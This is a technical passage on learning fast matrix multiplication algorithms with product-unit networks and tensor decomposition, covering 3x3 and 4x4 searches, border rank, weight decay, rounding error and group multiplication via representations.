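Tichavský, Phan and Cichocki (2016), in *Numerical CP Decomposition of Some Difficult Tensors*, had already studied how the error depends on the size of the coefficients. They fitted sums of rank-one tensors directly to the matrix-multiplication tensor instead of training on examples. In each run they fixed the sum of the squared coefficients and searched for the smallest error with that sum. They used a version of the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which estimates how the errors respond to changes in all coefficients together and can therefore take longer steps than gradient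 descent.

For 3 by 3 matrices with 23 products, they found an exact fit after only a few random starts, with a sum of squared coefficients of 150. With 22 products and a sum of 594, the best relative error was still about 0.0016. Allowing larger coefficients brought the error towards zero with 22 or 21 products, but not with 20. They conjectured that the border rank is 21.

Smirnov's scheme shows that it is at most 20. Their search missed approximations that exist, even though it worked directly on the tensor with a strong optimiser.

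### Networks with 16 to 24 units

In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, Paolo Andreini and colleagues made the comparison with networks that learn from examples. They trained their product-unit network, MatMulNet, on 10,000 pairs of 3 by 3 matrices, with entries drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the products of those pairs. They tested it on another 1,000 pairs. At each width from 16 to 24, they did seven runs from random weights, and they counted a run as successful if its average squared error on the test pairs fell below 10⁻³.

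| Width | Successful runs | Lowest test loss | Lowest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 of 7 | 0.0771 | 0.480 |
| 17 | 0 of 7 | 0.0621 | 0.441 |
| 18 | 0 of 7 | 0.0556 | 0.398 |
| 19 | 0 of 7 | 0.0482 | 0.388 |
| 20 | 0 of 7 | 0.0257 | 0.278 |
| 21 | 0 of 7 | 0.0136 | 0.200 |
| 22 | 1 of 7 | 0.000328 | 0.031 |
| 23 | 4 of 7 | 0.000194 | 0.024 |
| 24 | 5 of 7 | 0.0000515 | 0.012 |

The threshold of 10⁻³ still allows a relative error of about 5.5 percent, because the expected loss for matrices of this size with random entries of this kind is a third of the squared relative error. None of these networks was exact at this stage. Elser's success rate of 64 percent with 23 units is therefore not directly comparable to the four out of seven here, since Elser counted only runs that were exact to within rounding.

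Andreini and colleagues stopped the training runs by hand. The networks with 16 and 17 units went through the training data 830,690 times, those with 18 to 22 units about 28,600 times, and the two widest between 7,000 and 9,200 times. The wider networks did better despite making fewer passes through the data, so unequal training can't explain their advantage.

The largest drop in the table comes between 21 and 22 units, where the lowest loss falls by a factor of 41. This drop alone doesn't show that 22 products are enough for an exact algorithm. A high loss also doesn't show that a small error is impossible. The best runs at 20 and 21 units had relative errors of 28 and 20 percent, although weights with arbitrarily small error exist at both widths.

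Eleven runs with 22, 23 or 24 units failed, and eight of them ended with a relative error between 0.194 and 0.197. Leaving out one of the 27 multiplications in the schoolbook method would give an error of 0.192.

### Refining the networks with 22 and 23 units

To find out how the best networks would change with further optimization, Andreini and colleagues continued with the Levenberg–Marquardt method and computed the error from all 729 cells of the tensor instead of from examples. They limited the size of each weight and raised the limit step by step, starting each search from the previous result.

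| Products | Decomposition weight | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 74 | 0.20 |
| 22 | 630,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 23 | 76 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

With 22 products, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the weight (the measured power was −1.02), as in the small example with ε, and showed no sign of reaching zero at a finite weight. With 23 products, the error fell to the level of the computer's rounding with no weight larger than 0.8.

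The approximation with 22 products also becomes harder to use as it gets more accurate. Neural networks often run on 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. When terms in the hundreds of thousands cancel, rounding at that precision can leave errors of a few hundredths, far more than the 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ that the weights would give without rounding.

A separate experiment changed the target instead of the limit, starting from the tensor that a trained 22-unit network computed and moving in small steps towards the matrix-multiplication tensor. The weights were adjusted at each step. The relative error fell from 0.0138 to 0.0065 while the decomposition weight rose from 896 to 2,192. The path turned back about 59 percent of the way along.

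The solution with 23 products has decimal coefficients, which Andreini and colleagues did not convert to exact numbers. Tichavský and colleagues had a procedure for this. They first changed the basis to make as many coefficients as possible zero. Then they set the remaining ones to 1 or −1 one at a time, refitting the others after each change and choosing a different coefficient if the fit was lost. This gave a method for multiplying a 3 by 3 matrix by a 3 by 2 matrix with 15 products, using only the coefficients 0, 1 and −1.

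An exact version could be compared with the known schemes. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3x3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large collection of schemes with 23 products and compares them by rank pattern, which records the ranks of each product's three lists of coefficients when they are written as matrices. Two schemes with different patterns can't be versions of each other. A shared pattern is weaker evidence of a match than the determinants are for 2 by 2 matrices, because many distinct schemes have the same pattern. Schemes also differ in how many additions they need. The lowest known number without a change of basis is 55, for a scheme other than Laderman's.

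### A search for approximate schemes

An approximate scheme is a family of networks, one for each value of ε. In the small example, the weights are 1, ε, 1/ε and so on. Andreini and colleagues tried to learn such families for 3 by 3 matrices. They wrote every weight as a sum of powers of ε, from ε⁻² to ε⁴ in the main version, and trained the coefficients. They planned to lower ε from 0.1 to 0.001 during training.

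None of the 126 searches with 16 to 21 products reached a loss below 0.011. The runs stopped after about a week each, with ε still above 0.098. When ε is almost constant, such a model is an ordinary network whose weights are written in a complicated way, and it performed about as well as one. With 21 products, for example, the average loss was 0.0207, compared with 0.0198 for the ordinary networks.

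Even a low loss would not have shown that a family approaches matrix multiplication. For that, all terms with negative powers of ε must cancel in the complete tensor, and the part without ε must equal the matrix-multiplication tensor. The training enforced neither condition. Andreini and colleagues tentatively suggest that future exact searches try 19 products first and then 18, because the drop in loss from 18 to 19 was the clearest relative to the variation between runs. The runs also failed with 20 products, where a suitable family exists, so their failure with fewer products is only weak evidence about the border rank.

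### Random starts fail for 4 by 4 matrices

For 4 by 4 matrices, Andreini and colleagues replaced the training examples with the exact expected loss, which they computed from the tensor. They made 400 runs from random weights at each of four widths, using four step sizes.

| Products | Exact solutions found | Lowest relative error | Average k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0 of 400 | 0.217 | 7.41 |
| 47 | 0 of 400 | 0.217 | 6.58 |
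| 48 | 0 of 400 | 0.177 | 5.73 |
| 49 | 0 of 400 | 0.125 | 5.11 |

Nearly every run stalled at a relative error close to √(k/64) for some whole number k, which is the error from leaving out k of the 64 schoolbook multiplications. The best run with 49 products had k = 1. When the researchers refined a few of these networks further, the error stayed near a level of this form even as the weight grew to between 100,000 and a million.

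The rational version of AlphaEvolve's scheme multiplies 4 by 4 matrices exactly with 48 products, and two levels of Strassen's method do so with 49. The obstacle is finding an exact method from a random start. Tichavský and colleagues had also found this almost impossible for matrices of this size, because the search can get stuck in so many places.

Training can reach an exact solution if it starts near one. Andreini and colleagues added random noise to the known scheme with 48 products. When the noise was half the typical size of the scheme's nonzero coefficients, training with the smaller of two step sizes led to an exact solution, to within rounding, from 97 of 100 starts. It succeeded from 23 starts when the noise was 0.6 times that size, and from none when it was 0.7 times.

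In eleven of the failed runs from these noisy starts, the error kept falling as the weight grew past 10,000. In five of those, it fell in inverse proportion to the weight, as it did with 22 products for 3 by 3 matrices. Yet an exact scheme with 48 products exists, and these runs had started near it.

### Reading a low test loss

A trained network with a low test loss may be close to an exact algorithm, on a path of ever better approximations, or stuck. Refining its weights further can help to tell which:

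| State of the network | Error during refinement | Decomposition weight |
|---|---|---|
| Near an exact algorithm | Falls to the level of rounding | Settles at a finite value |
| Diverging approximation | Keeps falling | Keeps growing |
| Plateau | Stops well above zero | May grow or stay put |

Before refinement, the best networks with 22 and 23 units had relative errors of 0.031 and 0.024, and their losses did not indicate how differently they would behave.

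A plateau is easy to recognise for 3 by 3 matrices, because leaving out a single multiplication adds 0.0123 to the expected loss. But the loss is an average over all n² entries of the answer, so the same omission adds less for larger matrices, namely 1/(9n²) when the entries are between −1 and 1. From 11 by 11 matrices onwards, a network could leave out a multiplication and still meet the threshold of 10⁻³. Computing every cell of the tensor reveals the missing term at any size.

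### Whether 22 products could be enough

Tichavský and colleagues, Elser, and Andreini and colleagues each used a different optimiser to search for ways to multiply 3 by 3 matrices. With 23 products their searches could reach an exact method to within rounding, but with 22 they found only approximations with growing weights. Andreini and colleagues therefore adopt the working hypothesis that multiplying 3 by 3 matrices of real numbers takes 23 products. The failures at 22 are stronger evidence than those for 4 by 4 matrices, because for 3 by 3 matrices the same searches succeed with 23 products, where solutions exist.

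The question is settled for coefficients modulo 2, where *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proved that 22 products are not enough. The proof lists, up to symmetry, the sets of 22 weighted sums of A's entries that such a scheme might use. A program then tried to complete each of the 75,327,600 sets that passed a series of tests, and failed every time. The proof checker Lean verified the result. The result explains why earlier computer searches modulo 2 found no scheme with 22 products.

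The proof also excludes 22-product schemes with whole-number coefficients, because these stay correct modulo 2. A network with 22 product units and weights of −1, 0 and 1 therefore cannot be exact. The proof excludes coefficients that are fractions with odd denominators too, because odd numbers can be inverted modulo 2. A scheme with 22 products for real numbers would need some coefficients that are irrational or have even denominators, such as ½.

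Trained weights can take such values, and the training runs don't rule them out. Each run explores only the area around its starting point. There are thousands of different schemes with 23 products for a run to find, while one with 22 might be rare. The 4 by 4 runs show that a search can miss an exact method in all 400 attempts, and that weights can diverge even when an exact method with the same number of products exists.

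## What training rewards

A seven-unit network that multiplies 2 by 2 matrices exactly must use Strassen's method in some basis. With an eighth unit, the network can also use the schoolbook method, and both methods have the same loss. Any preference between them must come from the path gradient descent takes from its starting weights, or from a penalty the experimenter adds to the loss.

### Small starting weights

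Gradient descent from very small weights tends to build a sum of rank-one tensors one term at a time. Razin, Maman and Cohen explained why in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (2021). They studied tensor completion, in which gradient descent fits a sum of rank-one terms to the known cells of a table and the sum predicts the other cells. A product-unit network computes such a sum, with three lists of weights per term.

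The speed at which one list changes depends on the other two lists in the same term. Suppose all three have length s. (From a small start they stay nearly equal, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps the differences between their squared lengths constant.) A small change to one list changes the term in proportion to s · s, so each list grows at the rate

ds/dt = g s²

where g measures how well the term's direction matches what the sum still lacks. The size of the term is m = s³, and it grows at the rate 3g m^(4/3). A term half as large as another therefore grows only 40 percent as fast.

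The equation has a simple solution: 1/s falls by g in every unit of time. Suppose g is 1 for two terms, and the lists of one start out 25 percent longer than those of the other:

| Starting lengths | Time until the longer lists reach 1 | Length of the shorter lists then | Ratio of the terms' sizes, start | Ratio of the terms' sizes, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.08 | 9 | 0.286 | 1.95 | 43 |
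| 0.01 and 0.008 | 99 | 0.038 | 1.95 | 17,576 |

The smaller the terms are at the start of training, the further the leading term gets ahead of the others. Once that term has filled in its part of the table, g drops for terms that point in the same direction, and another term takes the lead. If the error reaches zero early enough, most terms are still close to zero.

Razin and colleagues used gradient descent to fit a sum of 1,000 terms to 2,000 of the 10,000 cells in a 10 by 10 by 10 by 10 table of rank five. When the initial values were small enough, only five terms grew substantially, and the sum reproduced the hidden cells accurately. With fewer known cells, the fitted table had a lower rank than the true one.

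The theorem covers only the first term to grow. It requires the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and the switch between the two must happen at an error smaller than every known entry. The lists within each term must start with equal lengths, and one term must start sufficiently far ahead of the rest and point in a helpful direction. Under these conditions, if the starting values are scaled down far enough, the whole sum follows the path of a one-term model as closely and for as long as desired. The condition on the loss excludes known entries of zero, but 56 of the 64 entries in the 2 by 2 matrix-multiplication tensor are zero.

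A more basic difference is that in tensor completion, many tensors match the known entries, and a tendency toward low rank selects one of them. Examples of matrix products, however, determine every entry of the matrix-multiplication tensor, which has rank seven whether a network computes it with seven products or eight. So only a tendency to use few products, rather than a tendency toward low-rank tensors, would favour Strassen's method.

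*Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a similar result for another kind of factorisation, again with more terms than necessary and small random starting values. Its measure of complexity is tubal rank. A Fourier transform along the third direction of a three-way table gives one matrix for each frequency, and the tubal rank is the largest rank among these matrices. For 2 by 2 matrix multiplication the matrices are 4 by 4, so the tubal rank is at most four and cannot distinguish seven products from eight.

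### Why adding one term at a time may lead to eight

Adding the best-fitting term at each step doesn't always give the shortest sum. *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank* (Stegeman and Comon, 2009) proves that subtracting the best rank-one approximation from a typical 2 by 2 by 2 tensor of rank two leaves a tensor of rank three.

For matrix multiplication, we can calculate which first terms are best. To find how well two tables match, multiply them cell by cell and add up the results. Derksen (2013), in *On the Nuclear Norm and the Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors*, proved that a rank-one tensor of length 1 has a match of at most 1 with the matrix-multiplication tensor. Every schoolbook product reaches this limit. Strassen's p₁ covers two of the tensor's eight ones, but it has length √8, so at length 1 its match is only 2/√8. Adding a term at its best size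 reduces the squared error by the square of its match:

| First term | Match at length 1 | Squared error, starting from 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any schoolbook product | 1 | 7 |
| Strassen's p₁ | 0.71 | 7.5 |
| Any other Strassen product | 0.5 | 7.75 |

After one schoolbook product, another is again the best choice. Any term's match with the remaining schoolbook products cannot exceed the sum of its absolute values over all eight products, which is still at most 1. A process that always adds a best next term can therefore build the entire schoolbook method in eight steps. Each of Strassen's products is a poor choice individually because it adds errors that other products have to cancel.

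Gradient descent doesn't have to follow this sequence, since it keeps adjusting all terms at once. Still, many failed runs for 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 matrices stalled at an error equal to that of one or more missing schoolbook products, which fits this picture. The 3 by 3 runs in *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* started from weights with a typical size of 1, so they don't test what happens when training starts from small weights.

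Training depends on the network's width (its number of terms) as well as its starting scale. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) calculated the average loss during training for tables with ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, in the limit of large tables and many terms. For a three-way table with sides of length p, H terms and starting weights of typical size σ, training is "lazy" if H is far larger than p² and Hσ³ is also large, but p²Hσ⁶ is not. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, and many terms each move slightly. Nothing in such training favors ending with a few active terms. If σ is small enough that Hσ³ stays roughly constant as the network grows, the terms change substantially. These limits are only a rough guide to the 2 by 2 matrix product, which has p = 4 and needs only seven or eight terms.

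Yarotsky and colleagues also point out that the parts of their diagonal table all have equal strength, so a network learns them at the same time. They expect a network to learn the parts one after another if some are stronger. According to Derksen, the eight schoolbook terms also have equal strength. Any order in which a network learned them would have to come from the random starting weights.

### Weight decay

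Many experimenters add a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. This is called weight decay because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Among networks with the same error, it favours the one with the smallest sum of squares.

The smallest sum that a method allows follows from its decomposition weight, in which each unit counts with the product m of the lengths of its three lists. Scale can shift between the lists as long as m stays the same, and the sum of their squared lengths is smallest when all three are equal. It is then 3m^(2/3). The eight schoolbook products have m = 1 each. In Strassen's method, p₁ has m = 2√2 and the other six products have m = 2:

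- Schoolbook: 3 · 8 · 1 = 24
- Strassen: 3(2 + 6 · 2^(2/3)) ≈ 34.6

A change of basis can lower the sum of squared weights for seven products, but not to 24. In *Strassen's algorithm is not optimally accurate*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2024) proved a lower limit on the size of the three weight matrices in any seven-product method. This limit implies that the sum of squares is at least 30, and one of their methods reaches 30.

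| Method for 2 by 2 matrices | Products | Decomposition weight | Smallest sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Dumas and colleagues | 7 | 12.07 | 30 |
| Strassen | 7 | 14.83 | 34.6 |
| Winograd's variant with 15 additions | 7 | 17.85 | 38.3 |

Weight decay favours the schoolbook method over every method with seven products. How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty and on whether gradient descent can move from one method to the other. Training doesn't necessarily find methods with a low decomposition weight by itself. For example, the ternary method that *StrassenNets* reports has a decomposition weight of 17.85, which is higher than that of Strassen's method.

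For 2 by 2 matrices, an exact method with any number of products has a decomposition weight of at least 8. This is because the matrix-multiplication tensor's inner product with itself is 8, and each product can contribute no more to that total than its own weight. The minimum weight is called the tensor's nuclear norm. Derksen proved that it is n³ for n by n matrices, and remarked that Strassen's method shows that a decomposition with the fewest terms need not have the smallest total weight. For 3 by 3 matrices, the minimum is 27, while the numerical solution with 23 products had a weight of about 76. For 2 by 2 matrices with seven products, Dumas and colleagues proved that the weight must exceed 11.75, so their method's weight of 12.07 is close to the lowest possible.

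We can't tell from the nuclear norm whether 24 is the smallest sum of squares at every width, because the sum of squares depends on m^(2/3), not m. The 2/3 power also means that splitting one schoolbook product evenly between two units raises the sum of squares from 3 to 3.78, although the decomposition weight stays at 1. Weight decay therefore discourages duplicates in a network with many spare units, and it can favour eight products over both fifty and seven.

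For some other tasks, the fewest products also have the smallest weights. Multiplying the complex numbers a + bi and c + di takes four real multiplications in the ordinary way. A method often attributed to Gauss takes three: ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). Dai and Lim (2022), in *Numerical stability and tensor nuclear norm*, give another with three, namely bd and

(a + b/√3)(c + d/√3) and (a − b/√3)(c − d/√3)

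The last two products add up to 2ac + 2bd/3. Subtracting 8bd/3 from this sum and halving the result gives the real part, ac − bd. Multiplying the difference between the two products by √3/2 gives the imaginary part, ad + bc.

| Method for complex numbers | Products | Decomposition weight | Smallest sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Gauss | 3 | 4.83 | 12.3 |
| Dai and Lim | 3 | 4 | 10.9 |

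Here weight decay favours a three-product method, though not Gauss's, over the ordinary one. Derksen gives a larger example, multiplying two polynomials with n coefficients each, where powers of x wrap around after n − 1. The direct method uses n² products and has a weight of n². The Fourier transform reduces this to n products of complex numbers and a weight of n√n, which is the minimum.

### Rounding errors

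Dai and Lim use the decomposition weight, under the name growth factor, to measure how badly rounding affects a method. Computers keep a fixed number of digits, and an error made early on is harmful if later steps magnify it. Dai and Lim proved that the error in each entry of the answer is at most about

(entries of A + entries of B + products + 1) · weight · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · u

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, and u is the largest relative error in one rounding. For 2 by 2 matrices, the first two factors come to 17 · 8 = 136 for the schoolbook method and 16 · 14.83 ≈ 237 for Strassen's.

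A small example shows where the extra error in Strassen's method comes from. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, with a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 0.123 and b₂₂ = 100. The schoolbook method gives c₁₂ = 1 · 0.123 + 0 · 100 = 0.123, which is exact. Strassen's method computes p₃ = 1 · (0.123 − 100), which rounds to −99.9, and p₅ = (1 + 0) · 100 = 100. Adding them cancels the 100s but gives 0.1 instead of 0.123, because rounding p₃ lost the last two digits of b₁₂.

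In Dai and Lim's tests on random matrices, the schoolbook method was the most accurate, followed by Strassen's and then Winograd's variant, as expected from their weights. Applying a method to blocks within blocks magnifies the differences. For this reason, Dumas and colleagues looked for seven-product methods with lower weights, and the ones they found were more accurate in practice than Strassen's. The method with the lowest weight has coefficients such as √3/2. After they reused as many intermediate results as they could, it took 24 additions and 12 multiplications or divisions by constants.

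Rounding error hardly affects the choice between methods in small training experiments. With 32-bit numbers and matrix entries between −1 and 1, the bound on rounding error for Strassen's method on 2 by 2 matrices is about 0.00006, too small to noticeably change the loss.

### What a dense layer costs

Strassen's saving depends on which operations one counts. Theorists count only multiplications of data by data. Dai and Lim explain that multiplications by constant coefficients don't count because the coefficients are fixed in advance and an engineer can build them into the program or circuit. A trained network usually has dense layers, which connect every input to every unit, and it multiplies by every weight, including zeros. Each product unit has four weights for A, four for B and four for C.

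| Operation count for 2 by 2 matrices | Seven units, Strassen | Eight units, schoolbook |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications of data by data | 7 | 8 |
| Weights in a dense network | 84 | 96 |
| All multiplications in a dense network | 91 | 104 |
| Additions in a dense network | 66 | 76 |
| Nonzero weights | 36 | 24 |

A dense network with seven units takes less computation than one with eight only because it is smaller. Both take far more than a hand-coded schoolbook method, which uses eight multiplications and four additions. If a program skips zero weights, the eight-unit network takes less computation than the seven-unit one. The ordinary training loss does not include the amount of computation.

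Ternary weights (−1, 0 or 1) preserve Strassen's saving because applying them takes only additions and subtractions. Ordinary real weights add 84 multiplications to Strassen's seven in the 2×2 case, though these matter less when the matrix entries are themselves large blocks.

Suppose a network splits each of two matrices into four blocks and multiplies the blocks by the schoolbook method. If additions and multiplications count equally, a network with Strassen's ternary weights and 18 additions needs fewer operations than the schoolbook method applied to the full matrices once they are at least 16 by 16. With 84 real weights, that threshold rises to 148 by 148.

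## Group multiplication learned with product units

The networks described so far received the entries of two matrices as input. Shutman and colleagues trained product-unit networks on a task whose data contain no matrices. Each input specifies two symmetries of a figure, and the network must output the symmetry produced by applying one after the other. Since matrices can represent symmetries, a network could solve the task by finding suitable matrices and multiplying them. It could then reduce the number of multiplications as Strassen did.

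Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had raised this possibility in an appendix to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They thought that networks trained on such tasks multiply matrices internally, and hypothesized that the networks do this with "some efficient matrix algorithm, such as Strassens" instead of entry by entry.

### The symmetries of a triangle

Six movements leave an equilateral triangle looking the same: doing nothing, turning it by 120 or 240 degrees, and flipping it over one of three axes. The product ab means doing b first and then a. The product of any two movements is one of the six, (ab)c = a(bc), one movement changes nothing, and each can be undone. A set with a product that has these properties is called a group. If r is the turn by 120 degrees and f is one of the flips, the six elements are 1 (doing nothing), r, r², f, rf and r²f. The order of multiplication matters because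 rf and fr are different flips.

The network receives the elements a and b as two one-hot lists, each with a 1 in the element's position and zeros elsewhere. For example, the list for r is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network returns six numbers, and the position of the largest is its answer.

When a product unit takes a weighted sum of a one-hot list, the result is the weight at the position of the 1. Each unit holds three lists of six weights, one for each input and one for the output. For inputs a and b, it multiplies its weights for a, b and c and adds the result to output c. The simplest solution is a lookup table with 36 units, one for each pair. For example, the unit for r and f has a single 1 in each list, at r, f and rf respectively. A lookup table for a group with n elements needs n² units and has no entry for a pair missing from the training examples.

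The target is again a three-way table, with a 1 in the cell for a, b and c if ab = c and a 0 otherwise. As with matrices, the smallest width at which a network can compute the product exactly is the rank of this table.

### Matrices that multiply like the symmetries

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. The triangle group has three basic representations, from which all its others can be built:

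- Every element gets the number 1.
- The turns and the element 1 get the number 1, and the flips get −1. This is the sign.
- Every element gets the 2 by 2 matrix ρ that carries out the movement in the plane. ρ(r) has the rows (−½, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −½), and ρ(f) has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).

Multiplying the last two matrices gives the rows (−½, √3/2) and (√3/2, ½), which is the matrix of the flip rf.

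The whole multiplication table follows from these three representations. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. To test whether c = ab, compute abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the movement that undoes c. The result is 1 exactly when c is the right answer, and the following sum detects this:

(1 + sign(abc⁻¹) + 2 · trace ρ(abc⁻¹)) / 6

| abc⁻¹ is | First term | Sign | 2 · trace | Sum divided by 6 |
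|---|---|---|---|---|
| the element 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| a turn | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| a flip | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A similar formula holds for every finite group, with one term per irreducible representation, so the task splits into parts that can be computed separately and then added.

The first two terms take one product unit each. The sign of abc⁻¹, for instance, is the product of the signs of a, b and c. The third term is the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. Written out in full, it has eight terms, each an entry of ρ(a) times an entry of ρ(b) times an entry of ρ(c)⁻¹. That takes eight units. But Strassen's method writes a product AB as seven terms of the form uₖ(A)vₖ(B)Wₖ. Multiplying by ρ(c)⁻¹ and taking the trace gives

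trace ρ(abc⁻¹) = Σₖ uₖ(ρ(a)) · vₖ(ρ(b)) · trace(Wₖ ρ(c)⁻¹)

Each of the seven terms is a product of three numbers, one determined by a, one by b and one by c, so a single product unit can compute it. For Strassen's p₁, the number for a is the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a). The unit's list for a is therefore (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0). Its list for b is the same, and its output weights are one third of these values.

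The triangle group thus needs 1 + 1 + 7 = 9 units. It would need 10 if the network multiplied the 2 by 2 matrices by the schoolbook method, and a lookup table would need 36.

Only six different matrices ρ occur, but every 2 by 2 matrix is a weighted sum of them, so a bilinear formula that multiplies these six correctly also multiplies all 2 by 2 matrices correctly. If the part of the network that multiplies the matrices is exact and has seven units, then by de Groote's theorem the units carry out Strassen's method in some basis.

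### Three types of real representation

The weights in these experiments are real numbers, but many groups have basic representations that require complex numbers. Shutman and colleagues therefore use a real version of the theory with three types of representation. Let d be the size of the matrices and m_d the fewest products needed to multiply two real d by d matrices.

| Type | What the matrices amount to | Products that are enough | For d = 2 |
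|---|---|---|---|
| I | Real d by d matrices | m_d | 7 |
| II | Complex matrices of half the size | 3m_(d/2) | 3 |
| III | Quaternion matrices of half the size | 8m_(d/2) | 8 |

A matrix with rows (p, −q) and (q, p) multiplies like the complex number p + qi, and multiplying two complex numbers requires only three real products. The same formulas work if p and q are themselves matrices, which gives the bound for type II. Quaternions are numbers with four real parts, whose products depend on the order of the factors. Multiplying two of them the ordinary way takes 16 real products, but a known trick reduces this to eight.

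For type I with d = 2, a network can save a product by using Strassen's method. For type II with d = 2, it can save one by using the three-product shortcut for complex numbers. For type II with d = 4, it can combine the two methods, which gives 3 · 7 = 21 products.

### How many units a group needs

Adding up the parts gives an upper limit on the width a group requires. Mathematicians had studied the same problem as multiplication in a group algebra, whose elements are weighted sums such as 2r + 3f. *Group-theoretic Methods for Bounding the Exponent of Matrix Multiplication* (2007) states that the rank of the whole is at most the sum of the ranks of the parts. The rank of the whole might be smaller than that sum, since one product might serve two parts at once. Strassen conjectured that the ranks of independent problems always add up, but Yaroslav Shitov later found counterexamples.

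For the groups that matter most here, the sum is exact. *Bounds for Bilinear Complexity of Noncommutative Group Algebras* (Pospelov, 2010) uses Alder and Strassen's lower bound of 2n − t, where n is the number of elements and t is the number of parts. For the triangle group, this is 12 − 3 = 9. Complex weights attain the bound whenever no representation is larger than 2 by 2. Real weights also attain it if all these representations are real, as they are for the symmetries of a regular polygon.

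The table below compares six groups. The dihedral group of order 32 consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon, and the cyclic group consists of the rotations of a regular 32-sided polygon. M₅(2) also has 32 elements, all products of two elements x and y with x¹⁶ = y² = 1 and yxy = x⁹. S₄ consists of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The column for ordinary rules counts the real multiplications in schoolbook matrix multiplication, with four for each complex product and 16 for each quaternion product.

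| Group | Lookup table | Ordinary rules | Short schemes | Proven necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 36 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Quaternion group, order 8 | 64 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Cyclic, order 32 | 1,024 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| Dihedral, order 32 | 1,024 | 60 | 53 | 53 |
| M₅(2) | 1,024 | 92 | 64 | 53 |
| S₄ | 576 | 64 | 55 | 45 |

The dihedral group of order 32 has four representations by single numbers and seven by 2 by 2 matrices. Using these representations accounts for most of the reduction in product units, from 1,024 to 60. Strassen's method then removes one unit for each of the seven matrix representations, leaving 4 + 7 · 7 = 53.

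### Training one representation at a time

To see whether gradient descent finds the short schemes, Shutman and colleagues first trained the parts separately. They drew random starting weights only from lists that belong to one chosen representation, and trained the network on that representation's part of the table. They ran this 20 to 100 times at each width, using the complete multiplication table as training data.

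The smallest widths at which at least one run ended with a loss below 10⁻⁶ matched the three bounds, so a 2 by 2 part of type I needed seven units. This shows that training can find a short scheme but not how often it does. Elser's success rate for explicit 3 by 3 matrices is more informative about frequency.

The loss threshold of 10⁻⁶ is strict enough for 2 by 2 matrices. In a group of 32 elements, a 2 by 2 part of type I has a loss of 0.0039 when its units output zero, so the threshold corresponds to a relative error of about 1.6 percent. Six units can't get close to that error because the border rank of 2 by 2 matrix multiplication is seven.

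A loss below 10⁻⁶ doesn't establish that a 3 by 3 part is exact. In S₄ this threshold corresponds to a relative error of about 0.8 percent, and diverging approximations with only 22 products can have a smaller error.

### Why training separates into independent problems

A network trained from ordinary random weights has to find the representations by itself. Shutman and colleagues proved that once every unit belongs to a single representation, gradient descent on the complete table keeps each unit in its representation, and units in different representations don't affect each other.

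The reason lies in the formula for the correction to a unit's weights. The overlap of two lists is the sum of their position-by-position products. Another unit j affects the correction to unit i's list for a only through the overlap of their lists for b multiplied by the overlap of their lists for c. Lists from different representations always have an overlap of zero. For example, the sign has the list (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), and p₁ has the list (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0), so their overlap is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The correction to unit i therefore depends only on the target and on units of the same representation, and it changes unit i only within that representation.

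The argument needs every pair of elements in the training data. If some pairs are missing, the sums that should cancel are incomplete.

If the network is much narrower than the lookup table and its weights are already nearly sorted by representation, a small enough gradient step sorts them further. Shutman and colleagues have not proved that training gets close to the sorted state from an arbitrary start, even for addition modulo a prime. In their experiments it did, and the random starting weights determined which representation each unit ended up with.

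Other researchers had seen units specialize in similar networks. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), Gromov first constructed a solution of this kind by hand, for modular addition with squaring units. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) found that networks of squaring units trained on group operations learn features that correspond to the group's representations.

### Training on the whole task

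Shutman and colleagues then trained networks on whole groups, again with the complete table, and reported medians over 20 runs. These are the results for the dihedral group of order 32:

| Width | Accuracy | Total loss | Losses of the seven 2 by 2 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 0.013 | 0.0012 to 0.0024 |
| 53 | 100% | 0.002 | Five at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ or below, the others 0.00024 and 0.00049 |
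| 72 | 100% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | All at about 10⁻⁸ or below |

All three widths give perfect accuracy, although 32 units are far too few for an exact method. The network's answer is the position of the largest output, so the output values can be quite wrong as long as the correct position has the largest one. From accuracy alone, one would conclude that the task needs fewer products than Strassen's method provides.

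At the minimal width of 53, a typical run is not exact. In a group of this size, leaving out one schoolbook product from a 2 by 2 part adds 1/2,048, or 0.00049, to the loss, which matches the median loss of one of the two weak parts. A part with six units would be expected to have about this loss, since networks with six units for explicit 2 by 2 matrices stalled near the same relative error. The median total loss of 0.002 corresponds to about four missing products.

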